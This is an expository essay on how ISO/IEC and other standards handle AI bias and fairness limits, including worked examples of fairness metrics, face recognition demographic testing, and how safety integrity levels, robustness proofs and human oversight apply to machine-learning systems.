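SC 42 has published two documents on bias, and neither sets a limit on how differently a system may treat two groups of people. The right limit depends on the use, as it does for other qualities, but people also disagree about which quantity should be equal across groups, and the main candidates usually cannot all be equal at once. Numerical limits exist elsewhere, for example in American employment rules. ISO/IEC has come closest to a usable test in face recognition.

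### Bias, its sources and its treatment

The ISO/IEC technical report *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (TR 24027, 2021) defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups". This includes unobjectionable differences. A university that mostly hires people with relevant qualifications is biased in this sense, and a classifier without any bias would put everything in the same class. The report uses "unwanted bias" for the kind that can lead to unfair results. It does not define fairness because ideas of fairness vary across cultures, generations and political opinions.

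Some disagreements would remain however the system was redesigned. In the report's example, an AI system awards scholarships. An admissions officer wants to spread the awards across regions, while a professor wants one for a promising student in a particular field. The university cannot always satisfy both, so it should state its priorities openly to choose a suitable measure.

The report sorts the sources of unwanted bias into three groups.

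| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| Human cognitive bias | An engineer uses white dresses to identify wedding photos, although they are customary only in some cultures and periods |
| Data | Records of re-offending cover only people whom the police caught, so heavier policing of one group looks like more crime |
| Engineering decisions | A developer sorts heights into "tall", "average" and "short", with limits that put most of one gender in the lower two classes |

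Deleting a sensitive field from the data often does not remove the bias. A hiring tool with no gender field can still infer gender from occupation or from titles such as Mr and Ms. A tool that favours years of continuous service would disadvantage people who took time off to care for relatives.

The treatment steps follow the system's life cycle. At the start, the developer consults the people the system will affect and sets acceptance criteria. During development, the developer can rebalance the training data, penalise the model for differences between groups, or apply different cut-off scores to different groups. The developer then tests the system and keeps monitoring it after release, because its users, its purpose and social norms can change. Some treatments are illegal in some places; US law, for example, has banned separate cut-offs by race or sex in employment tests since 1991.

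According to an ISO/IEC report, a developer testing for fairness chooses the relevant groups, the measures and an allowable difference, or "delta". The system can count as sufficiently fair if the groups' results are within "a sufficiently small delta" of each other. The report gives no value for delta. The ISO/IEC drafting rules would not allow such a phrase in a requirement, but the report contains no requirements.

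The second document does contain requirements. It is Technical Specification TS 12791, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (ISO/IEC, 2024), published in October 2024 after a vote on the final draft between June and September. Under the final draft, an organisation must identify the people its system could affect, including those whose data it uses only for training. It must document its data sources, use representative test data, and test the data, the model and the whole system, including with extreme inputs for each group at risk. After release, it must keep checking that its bias treatments still work.

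Testing for bias can require information that the model should not receive. In one of the draft's examples, a lender trains a credit-rating system without data on gender. The lender can still collect applicants' gender separately so testers can compare the results for men and women.

The organisation must set "appropriate tolerances for functional correctness" as acceptance criteria before it evaluates the system, and justify them. Criteria for the system's outputs must be quantitative. If the system is more often correct for one group than for another, the organisation must tell the relevant stakeholders and explain why. It must also name the stakeholders who took part in the decision, and those stakeholders must indicate whether they are satisfied.

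The rules in TS 12791 improve on ISO/IEC 42001 by requiring a vendor to choose a threshold before it sees its test results and to disclose differences in accuracy. But TS 12791 does not fix the threshold, so a vendor could set a very generous one and still conform, as long as it justified its choice.

### Three things that could be equal

Researchers have proposed many measures of fairness between groups, but three are enough to show the difficulty. In the formulas, Y = 1 means a person is qualified, Ŷ = 1 means the system recommends them, and A is the person's group. P(X | Z) is the probability of X among people for whom Z is true.

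Demographic parity requires the system to recommend the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equalised odds requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in each group. Qualified people then have the same chance of a recommendation whichever group they belong to, and so do unqualified people:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for both y = 1 and y = 0

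Predictive parity requires the same precision in each group, so that a recommendation is equally reliable for both:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

TR 24027 defines the first two. It also defines each half of equalised odds separately, as "equality of opportunity" (equal true positive rates) and "predictive equality" (equal false positive rates). Predictive equality is different from predictive parity, which has no entry in the report.

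Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for jobs. The share who are qualified, called the base rate, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. A hiring tool has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and recommended | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified and recommended | 100 | 160 |
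| All recommended | 500 | 320 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Equalised odds holds exactly, but the other two conditions fail. Half of the recommended people in group B are unqualified, compared with a fifth in group A, so an employer might start to distrust recommendations for group B. Group B's selection rate is also 0.64 times group A's.

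Improving one measure makes another worse. To raise precision in group B to 0.80 while still finding 160 of its qualified applicants, the vendor would have to cut the group's false positive rate to 0.05. The tool would then recommend only 200 people from group B, and the ratio of selection rates would fall from 0.64 to 0.40. The vendor could instead equalise the selection rates by having the tool recommend 500 people from group B, but only 200 of the group's applicants are qualified, so precision could not exceed 0.40.

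### What the impossibility results rule out

The conflict in this example is general. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Alexandra Chouldechova derived it from an identity that holds for any yes/no classifier, where p is a group's base rate:

False positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × true positive rate

If a useful classifier has the same precision and true positive rate for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates will differ between the groups unless it makes no false positives.

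Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions. Scores should be calibrated in each group, so that of the people with a score of 30%, about 30% turn out to be positive cases. The average score of positive cases should be the same in both groups, and the average score of negative cases should also be the same in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the system predicts perfectly.

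Both papers respond to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of re-offending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not re-offend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. The developer replied that its ratings predicted re-offending about equally well for both groups. Both claims could be true because they used different measures and the two groups had different recorded rates of re-offending.

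Despite these results, a standard can still choose one measure and set a limit on it. It can also allow small differences on several measures, provided the groups' base rates are close. If the base rate were 50% in group A and 45% instead of 20% in group B, the same hiring tool would have a precision of 0.80 in group A and 0.77 in group B, and the ratio of selection rates would be 0.94. A standard that tolerated gaps of this size could require all three kinds of fairness at once with these base rates, but not with base rates of 50% and 20%.

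The theorems also take the base rates as given. But "qualified" may mean only that past recruiters liked similar people, and "re-offended" may mean only that the police made an arrest. If those records are biased, a system can satisfy equalised odds when measured against them and still be unfair. Where fairness measures do conflict, mathematics cannot settle which one to give up.

### Who has chosen a number

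The best-known limit is the American four-fifths guideline, which is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is below 80% of the most successful group's rate. The figure came from a California advisory panel earlier in the 1970s.

The worked example, at 0.64, would fall below this threshold. So would both hiring tools from the certification audit, at 0.6 and 0.7, even though the first met its vendor's own minimum of 0.5.

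The 80% guideline is a rule of thumb for deciding which cases deserve attention. An employer whose selection method falls below 80% can defend it by showing that it is related to the job. The agencies may also disregard a gap that is based on very few people, or object to a smaller gap if it is statistically and practically significant. In April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing liability for this kind of unintentional discrimination.

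New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The summary includes the selection rate for each sex and for each racial or ethnic group, divided by the rate for the most selected group. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, although the figure might help an applicant bring a discrimination case.

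*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, found only 18 audit reports on the websites of 391 employers. The law gives employers considerable discretion to decide whether their tools fall within its scope, so a missing report does not prove a violation.

India's telecom standard for rating fairness, TEC 57050:2023, comes from the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government body. Agarwal and Nene count it among the few standards that set out a procedure for assessing AI systems. (Agarwal works for India's Department of Telecommunications, which the centre is part of.) The assessor first examines the risk of bias, then determines thresholds for the chosen measures, and finally tests the system. The assessor therefore sets thresholds in each assessment rather than applying national ones.

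| Rule | Measure | Limit | Who chose the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US four-fifths guideline | Ratio of selection rates | 0.8, as a rule of thumb | Federal agencies |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Ratio of selection rates, or of the shares with above-average scores | None | The city council left it out |
| TEC 57050 | Chosen for the system | Varies | Whoever sets the thresholds for the assessment |
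| TS 12791 | Chosen for the system | Varies | The organisation under test |

The American agencies could choose 80% because they had public duties under employment law, and courts could reject the figure in a particular case. New York's council members answer to voters. SC 42 has neither kind of authority. Its experts can advise on how to calculate a ratio, but nobody has asked them to decide how much inequality in hiring a society should accept.

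### Why face recognition is easier

ISO/IEC's strongest document on group differences comes from another subcommittee, SC 37, which covers biometrics, the recognition of people from features such as faces and fingerprints. The International Standard ISO/IEC 19795-10, *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024), sets requirements for measuring and reporting how performance varies between groups. National bodies approved it unanimously, according to Biometric Update's *Publication of ISO standard sets up biometric bias tests and measurement*.

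A face recognition system compares two photographs and calculates a similarity score. If the score reaches a cut-off, the system declares a match. It can wrongly match photographs of two different people (a false match) or fail to match two photographs of the same person (a false non-match).

Testers can count both errors because they know who is in each photograph. In hiring, nobody finds out how well the rejected applicants would have done. TR 24027 describes the same problem with parole, where no one can observe whether prisoners kept in prison would have re-offended. Whether two photographs show the same person is also a matter of fact, but a recruiter and an applicant may disagree about what "qualified" means.

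The group labels are less certain than the identities. The ISO/IEC standard distinguishes biological characteristics, such as age and skin lightness, from social constructs, such as ethnicity and gender, and has a clause on ground truth for demographic variables.

For two groups, a tester can calculate either the difference or the ratio between their error rates. For more than two, the standard lets the tester either divide the highest error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates or calculate the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The standard also covers statistical uncertainty and sample sizes, which are important because the errors are rare. If a group's true false match rate is 1 in 16,000, a test with 10,000 comparisons will more often than not find no false matches.

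NIST uses similar measures in its public tests of face recognition. According to *FRTE Demographics*, testers set each algorithm's cut-off so that its overall false match rate is 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. They then compare good-quality portraits of different people who share a sex, age group and region of birth, using 50 groups drawn from two sexes, five age groups and five regions. The summary table, last updated in March 2025, includes the ratio of the worst group's rate to the best group's, the ratio of the worst group's rate to the geometric mean, and the Gini coefficient.

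The differences can be very large. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a NIST scientist, gives these figures for a March 2023 algorithm at a single cut-off.

| People compared | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | About 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged up to 20 | About 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | About 1 in 72 |

The third rate is about 220 times the first. For these three groups alone, the geometric mean is about 1 in 610, and the worst rate is 8.5 times that mean. The ordinary average would give a ratio of only 2.2, because the two worst groups pull it up. The geometric mean is therefore better for revealing a group with an unusually high rate.

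An overall error rate could hide most of the difference between groups. Grother illustrates this with a system that searches for people in a database of 1,000 people from each of two groups. One group has a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, the other 1 in 10 million. The first group accounts for 20,000 of the 100,000 searches but 200 of the 208 false alarms. NIST reports false alarms and misses by sex and region of birth in its tests of such searches.

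The two errors have different causes. False non-matches depend heavily on the photographs, according to NIST. Poor lighting can make dark-skinned people harder to recognise, and a camera at a fixed height can make very tall or short people harder to recognise. False matches vary between groups even when the pictures are good, possibly because the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from some groups. An airport could reduce false non-matches with better lamps, but it may need another algorithm to reduce false matches. Raising the cut-off also reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. ISO/IEC 19795-10 helps testers find such differences between groups but gives no guidance on establishing their causes.

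It also covers only measurement and reporting, and sets no limit on the difference between groups. NIST's tests do not set one either, and Grother notes that they are not a form of certification. But a buyer could easily add a limit, and no SC 42 document on bias brings a buyer as close to a usable test. For example, a border agency might require a false match rate of no more than 1 in 10,000 in every group, which the algorithm in the table would clearly fail.

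It is unclear how widely the approach can be applied. Biometric Update reports that Yevgeniy Sirotin, who co-edited the standard, has suggested it could help people develop measures of bias for other AI applications. That seems plausible for speech recognition, where a tester can check the transcript against what the speaker said. It would be harder for AI used in lending and hiring. Even within biometrics, the standard does not cover systems that estimate emotion, gender or age. ISO/IEC's catalogue entry shows that the standard has been due for revision since January 2025.

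### Can law set the limit and a standard the measurement?

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) argues that European discrimination law cannot be reduced to a fixed metric. Judges decide case by case which people to compare, how large a disadvantage must be and what evidence can prove it. A court may also accept a large disadvantage if the employer had a legitimate aim and used proportionate means. A developer cannot write a formula for all of this in advance, because the answer depends on the facts and arguments in each case.

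Even the choice of comparison can change the result. Suppose a tool screens 100 men and 100 women for two jobs. It recommends 50% of both male and female applicants for the first job and 10% of both for the second.

| | Men recommended | Women recommended |
|---|---|---|
| First job | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 |
| Second job | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| Both jobs | 42 of 100 | 18 of 100 |

Overall, the ratio of selection rates is 0.43, far below four-fifths, but within each job it is 1. A court might decide that the comparison within each job is the right one. It might also ask why so few women applied for the first job, and whether the employer's advertisements had put them off. If they had, comparing only within each job would hide the discrimination.

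Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose a common statistical measure, "conditional demographic disparity", which compares groups within relevant categories such as jobs. Companies would report it as evidence, and judges would still decide whether the disparity was unlawful.

A standard could therefore specify the groups, formulas, test data and report format, and leave a legislature, regulator or court to set the limit. ISO/IEC 19795-10 already covers most of what such a standard would specify for biometrics. SC 42 would then not have to decide how much discrimination is acceptable, and a court could compare two vendors without first working out whether they had calculated the same thing.

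By choosing the fairness measure, whoever writes a standard could decide part of a case before any judge sees it. In the worked example, there is no difference between groups A and B under equalised odds, but the ratio of their selection rates is 0.64. The best remedy is probably to require vendors to publish several measures, together with the base rates, so that they cannot publish only the flattering one.

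Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) propose something similar in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*. They criticise the Act for addressing discrimination and bias without specifying measures or methods, which they think creates a liability risk that could deter investment. Companies would publish fairness results every year on a public platform, explaining each measure and flagging whether a standards body had audited the results. Readers could filter the results by characteristics such as sex. Users would choose the fairness criteria themselves. This would suit a well-informed buyer better than a rejected applicant, who would still need somebody to say which result was unacceptable.

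### The European draft and the healthcare project

CEN and CENELEC have adopted both of SC 42's bias documents, TR 24027 in 2023 and TS 12791 in 2024. The Estonian catalogue entry for TS 12791, CEN/CLC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), lists no related directive or regulation, so adoption has not by itself made it a harmonised standard.

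JTC 21 has been preparing its own standard for the AI Act. EN 18283 covers concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and to take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. It sets no numerical limit on bias. It also lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, under strict conditions to detect and correct bias. Without this permission, a provider might have no lawful way to calculate some fairness measures.

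The European draft could therefore improve on TS 12791 without setting an acceptable level of inequality. It could specify which measures providers should calculate for which kinds of system, how to handle small groups, and what to disclose. If it leaves all these choices to providers, two companies could still describe the same gap in ways that nobody can compare.

SC 42 has started a project specific to healthcare, TS 26312, on identifying and treating unwanted bias in AI. ISO's June 2026 catalogue listed it as an approved project at an early stage. Health authorities may already have a use for such work, since Singapore's edition of TR 24027, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (Singapore Standards, 2026), falls under the country's biomedical and health standards committee.

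Medicine often has better ground truth than hiring, because a biopsy or a later diagnosis can show whether a prediction was right. But according to ISO/IEC, some groups of patients have less complete medical records because their care is more fragmented, which can make predictions worse for them.

A poor choice of outcome to predict can do even more damage. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, examined an American system for finding patients who needed extra care. The system predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for illness. The health system had spent less on black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. A test that compared the predictions only with actual costs could have missed this bias.

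A healthcare specification could require developers to justify the outcome they use as ground truth. It could require more for a narrow task, such as detecting one disease in one kind of scan. If each patient had a confirmed diagnosis, testers could count missed cases and false alarms in each group almost as clearly as in face recognition. A health regulator could then set a limit on the difference between groups.

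## Can a standard say when an AI system is safe?

Engineers have had a scale of numerical limits for safety equipment, such as emergency shutdown systems, since IEC published IEC 61508 in 1998. The level of safety that equipment needs does not depend on whether it contains AI, but there is no settled way to show that a large neural network meets the limits. The difficulty with fairness is almost the reverse, because a tester can easily calculate a hiring tool's selection rates but people disagree about what the limit should be.

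### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 covers functional safety. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, lecture material from a Norwegian university, defines this as the safety that active systems achieve by responding to hazardous situations. For example, a sensor, a controller and a valve perform a "safety function" when they work together to shut off the flow as pressure rises. The definition excludes a thick tank wall because the wall does not respond to anything.

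Each safety function gets one of four safety integrity levels (SIL), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. If the function has to act less than once a year on average, engineers measure the level by the probability that the function fails when needed. If it acts more often or continuously, they measure the level by the number of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
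|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic, although many railway signalling functions meet it.

The required SIL depends on how much the function must reduce a risk. In one of Lundteigen's examples, the pressure in a tank would exceed its design limit once every 5 years without protection, and the tolerable frequency is once every 10,000 years. The protection must make the event 2,000 times rarer. If a single safety function provides all of that protection, it must fail at most 1 time in 2,000, which puts it in SIL 3. The owner could instead combine a SIL 2 function that fails at most 1 time in 100 with a separate protection, such as a mechanical relief valve, that fails at most 1 time in 20.

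Authorities, companies or society decide what risk is tolerable, depending on the sector, so the figure of 10,000 years does not come from IEC 61508. Part 5 of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), offers several methods for deriving a safety integrity level from a tolerable risk.

Engineers use different methods for hardware and software to show that a function meets its level. They calculate the rate of random hardware failures from records of how often each component fails, and add back-up components if necessary. They cannot calculate a rate like this for mistakes in the specification or the code, so IEC 61508 lists working methods that become stricter as the level rises. At SIL 3 and 4, for example, it highly recommends checks on error-prone parts of the programming language. An independent assessor reviews a sample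 of the work. Once the equipment is in use, the owner records its failures, recalculates the failure rate and tests it more often if the rate is too high.

A SIL 3 certificate for software is therefore mainly evidence of how carefully the software was developed, not of a measured failure rate.

### Where learned systems do not fit

Lundteigen concludes that the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit AI. The standard's table of software techniques lists AI for correcting faults but recommends against it at SIL 2 and above. That entry is under review, according to TR 5469, SC 42's report on AI in safety functions (also available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*, 2024). Changing the entry would not be enough, because the standard's methods rely on people being able to specify a system fully and then check it against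 the specification.

A programmer writing a shutdown system might start from the instruction "close the valve above 50 bar", and a tester can check the code against it. A network that detects people learns from training data instead of such an instruction. TR 5469 gives the example of a system that must detect all pedestrians. It is hard to define every case, such as a person in a wheelchair. If the training images include no wheelchairs, the system may fail to stop for someone in one even if every line of code is correct.

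The inputs can also change after testing. A factory might replace a sensor with a slightly different model, or the light might change with the seasons. Sometimes the right answer changes while the inputs stay the same. If a factory speeds up a machine, a worker at a distance that used to be safe may now be too close, even though the distance sensor's readings are the same.

A learned system's mistakes are also mostly systematic, which means they have a fixed cause in the design and will recur until somebody changes it. Back-up copies do not help against such failures. If two valves each stick 1 time in 100, independently of each other, both will stick at the same time 1 time in 10,000. But if a network misses 1 person in 100, a second copy that receives the same images will miss the same person, so the pair still misses 1 in 100. Training the second network on different data, or giving it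 a different sensor, can help. Both networks may still fail on the same cases, though, so engineers cannot simply multiply the two failure rates to get the rate for the pair.

Repairs to a neural network are also harder to check than repairs to conventional software. Engineers usually design conventional safety software so that they can test each protection separately. But adding pictures of wheelchairs to a network's training data might change how it responds to cyclists, so engineers would have to test its responses to both again.

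A learned system has a failure rate, but the rate depends on how often difficult cases occur. A network with no wheelchairs in its training data might do well in a warehouse and badly in a hospital corridor.

### How much testing would prove a level?

If engineers cannot calculate a failure rate from the system's parts, they can run the system and count its failures. Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is:

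P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T

The upper limit for SIL 3 is 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. To show that a system is below this limit, a developer would need 30 million hours (3 / 10⁻⁷) without a dangerous failure. One unit running day and night would take about 3,400 years.

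| Rate to show | Failure-free hours | Time for one unit | Time for 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁵ (SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| Below 10⁻⁶ (SIL 2) | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| Below 10⁻⁷ (SIL 3) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| Below 10⁻⁸ (SIL 4) | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |

A single dangerous failure raises the bound to about 4.7 / T, so the SIL 3 test would then need 47 million hours.

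IEC 61508 already covered this kind of evidence in 2000. An annex on existing software in Part 7 (BSI, 2000) gives statistical formulae and a table of the operating history needed for each safety integrity level.

A large fleet makes it easier to accumulate the hours needed, but those hours count only for one version of the system in one set of conditions. A developer who retrained the network every month would have to start again each time, or show that the change did not matter. Simulation can add many hours and cover situations too dangerous to stage, but somebody then has to show that the simulated people and cameras are enough like real ones.

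Functions that rarely have to act need far fewer tests. By the same reasoning, about 3,000 emergencies without a failure would show that a function fails less than 1 time in 1,000, the upper limit for SIL 3. A laboratory could stage 3,000 emergency stops, but they must resemble the emergencies that will occur in use. For example, tests with standing adults would provide little evidence of how well the function works for people in wheelchairs.

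Accuracy scores cannot replace these figures. A camera system that checks ten images a second with 99.9% accuracy makes 36 errors an hour. Most may be harmless because the next image corrects them, or one may last long enough to injure somebody. TR 5469 therefore treats accuracy as useful for managing training but generally not enough to ensure safety.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI on two scales. One is the usage level, which describes how the AI relates to the safety function.

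| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions | A network stops a robot when it detects a person |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A network warns a technician about a worn sensor |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function with automated decisions | An AI tool writes shutdown logic |
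| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions | An AI tool suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | An AI controller makes emergency shutdowns more or less frequent |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A demand forecast runs on an isolated computer |

The other scale is the technology class. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards, such as a simple formula whose parameters they understand. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. For Class III, no such methods were known when the report came out in 2024. Parts of the same product can be in different classes. The software library that runs a neural network might be in Class I, while the network itself is in Class II or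 III.

Existing standards are enough for Class I at every usage level, and for every class at level D. At levels A1 to C, Class II needs extra requirements, and there is no accepted way to show that a Class III system is safe. The scheme also assumes that a system finishes learning before anyone relies on it, except at level D, where it may continue to learn in use.

The boundary between Classes II and III matters most because it separates a network that might be acceptable in a safety function from one that is not. Which side a network falls on depends on whether the additional methods are good enough, and two assessors could disagree about that. TR 5469 presents the scheme only as an example.

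For Class II systems, the report suggests that engineers check that the data cover every dangerous scenario in their hazard analysis and all reasonable variations of each one. Each scenario should have enough varied data, and small changes to an input should not alter the result. The target failure rate helps determine how much test data engineers need.

TR 5469 also favors designing the system to stay safe when the AI fails, rather than relying on better AI alone. Engineers could build a conventional monitor under existing standards to keep the AI's commands within safe limits or switch to a simple back-up. Suppose a robot's AI controller issues a dangerous command less than once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these commands. If the two fail independently, the combined rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3. To support the AI's figure, the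 developer would need about 30,000 failure-free hours, which fifty robots could complete in 25 days. Showing that the AI met the SIL 3 limit without a monitor would take about 30 million.

This works best when a simple device can recognise the danger. A monitor can easily check whether a robot arm is moving too fast, but one that had to spot a pedestrian might need its own neural network. Limits that are too strict can also defeat the purpose of using AI, because the robot will then do little more than follow them.

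### From report to requirements

The planned TS 22440 series would turn TR 5469 into requirements in part 1, with guidance in part 2 and examples in part 3. ISO's June 2026 catalogue listed all three parts as committee drafts whose comment periods had closed. The period for part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

The series keeps the scope of TR 5469. According to a BSI notice, it applies to all types of AI and has specific details on machine learning. It also considers how security threats can affect safety. *Artificial intelligence*, DIN's project entry for part 1, says users should apply that part together with the relevant functional safety standards.

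This division of work is sensible. Machinery standards already have a method for setting the target for how often a press may injure a worker, so SC 42 does not have to decide it. TS 22440 could usefully add a rule on the evidence that a learned component needs at each level. If it requires only "sufficient" data and "appropriate" methods, the boundary between Classes II and III will stay as unclear as it is now.

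The car industry already has its own document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800. It is a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), which a committee can publish faster than an International Standard. ISO's road vehicles committee prepared it to work with ISO 26262, the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508. ISO's draft has clauses on applying ISO 26262 to AI and on how the AI work fits into safety work on the whole vehicle.

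ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A to D. For grade D, the usual target is fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour. That target covers a broken chip, but not a neural network that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow while running on a working chip. ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by the limits of a system's performance when nothing has broken.

ISO/PAS 8800 can be more specific than TS 22440 because it covers only road vehicles, whose makers already know many of the hazards. TS 22440 also has to cover factories, railways and medical equipment. A carmaker still has to work out the targets for its own network from the dangers its vehicle could cause, which depend on where and how fast it drives.

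### Proofs within a distance

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers one property that matters for safety, the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 divides methods for assessing robustness into statistical, formal and empirical. Part 2 gives a methodology for using formal methods, which rely on mathematical proof. Part 3, on statistical methods, was a Draft International Standard in June 2026, and the vote on it had closed.

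A common definition of robustness for a classifier f at an input x is:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The expression ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the original input x and a changed input x′. For a picture, it might be the largest change in the brightness of any pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 2, the condition covers every version of the picture in which no pixel has changed by more than 2. Testers could never try them all, because even a greyscale picture with only 100 pixels can have 5¹⁰⁰ such versions, or about 10⁷⁰.

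A proof can cover all of them at once. Take a very simple system that stops a robot if 3a − 2b is greater than zero, where a and b are two sensor readings. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, the result is 1.0 and the robot stops. If each reading can be wrong by up to ε, the lowest possible result is:

3(0.6 − ε) − 2(0.4 + ε) = 1 − 5ε

So the robot will stop whatever the errors are, as long as ε is below 0.2. Some formal methods do much the same for a neural network by calculating the range of possible values after each layer. The calculated ranges tend to become wider than the real ones, so the method may fail to prove something that is true. TR 5469 describes extending such guarantees to large networks as a continuing challenge.

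Statistical methods are easier to use on large networks because testers only have to run the network. Suppose they make 3,000 random changes to an input, all within ε, and the output stays the same. They can then be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of changes chosen in the same way would alter it. Unlike a proof, this result doesn't rule out exceptions within ε. It may be enough for random camera noise, but an attacker would look for those exceptions.

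The developer or the customer has to choose ε, because a suitable value depends on the sensor and the task. They could base it on how much the camera's noise alters each pixel. A developer who only wanted a good result could get one by choosing a tiny ε. A very large ε would also be unsuitable, because it would cover pictures that should get different answers.

Even with a good choice of ε, a network that has been proven robust can still be unsafe. If the network misses a person in the original picture, the proof guarantees that it will also miss the person in every slightly altered version. The proof also covers only the pictures that the testers chose and slightly altered versions of them, so it does not apply to an unfamiliar scene.

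Distance can also be a poor guide to real-life changes. Turning the camera slightly may alter many pixels by far more than 2, even though the scene is the same. Researchers have also caused networks to misclassify objects by putting stickers on them, which changes a small part of the picture a great deal. A buyer who reads that a network is "provably robust" should therefore ask for the value of ε, the definition of distance and the inputs that the proof covers.

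### Can a person take over?

If an AI system goes wrong, a person may be able to stop it. SC 42's 2024 specification TS 8200 covers the controllability of automated AI systems, including whether an operator can observe the system's state and how control passes from one party to another. Testers can measure both by asking operators to report what the system is doing and by timing the transfer of control.

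How quickly control must pass to a human operator often depends on the hazard. At 1.5 metres per second, the delivery robot mentioned earlier would travel 12 metres in the eight seconds its operator needs to take control. If it can detect the edge of a road only 6 metres ahead, the transfer must take less than four seconds, and even less if the robot needs room to brake. A standard for delivery robots could therefore set a maximum transfer time.

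ISO/IEC 42105, which had reached the final draft stage by June 2026, concerns human oversight more broadly, but only as guidance.

Oversight is also harder to test than a stop button, because the overseer first has to notice that something is wrong. An organisation could mix known errors into the AI's output and count how many the overseer catches. If the overseer catches 80 out of 100, one error in five gets through, whereas even a SIL 1 function must fail less than one time in ten. The overseer might also catch fewer errors in ordinary use, because they would probably be less alert when errors were rare.

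Human intervention can add danger. In an example from the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a driver does not understand why an autonomous car is going so carefully and takes control, unaware of black ice on the road. Checking that a stop button works would not reveal this danger, so a useful test of oversight would also count how often people override the system when it is right.

### Can a model be safe on its own?

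Some researchers argue that safety is a property of a whole system in use, so nobody can certify a model alone as safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and described safety as the product of interactions between systems, users and contexts. It found that 166 of the benchmarks used pass/fail rates as their main or only measure. Such a rate does not give the probability of harm, because it leaves out how often each situation arises in use. It also leaves out how serious the harm would be, and only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished levels of severity. Yu and colleagues cite safety integrity levels as an example of how engineers turn acceptable risk into a target probability.

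Safety engineers largely share this view of systems. A SIL applies to a particular safety function, such as preventing excess pressure in one tank, so the same controller could be adequate for one tank and inadequate for another.

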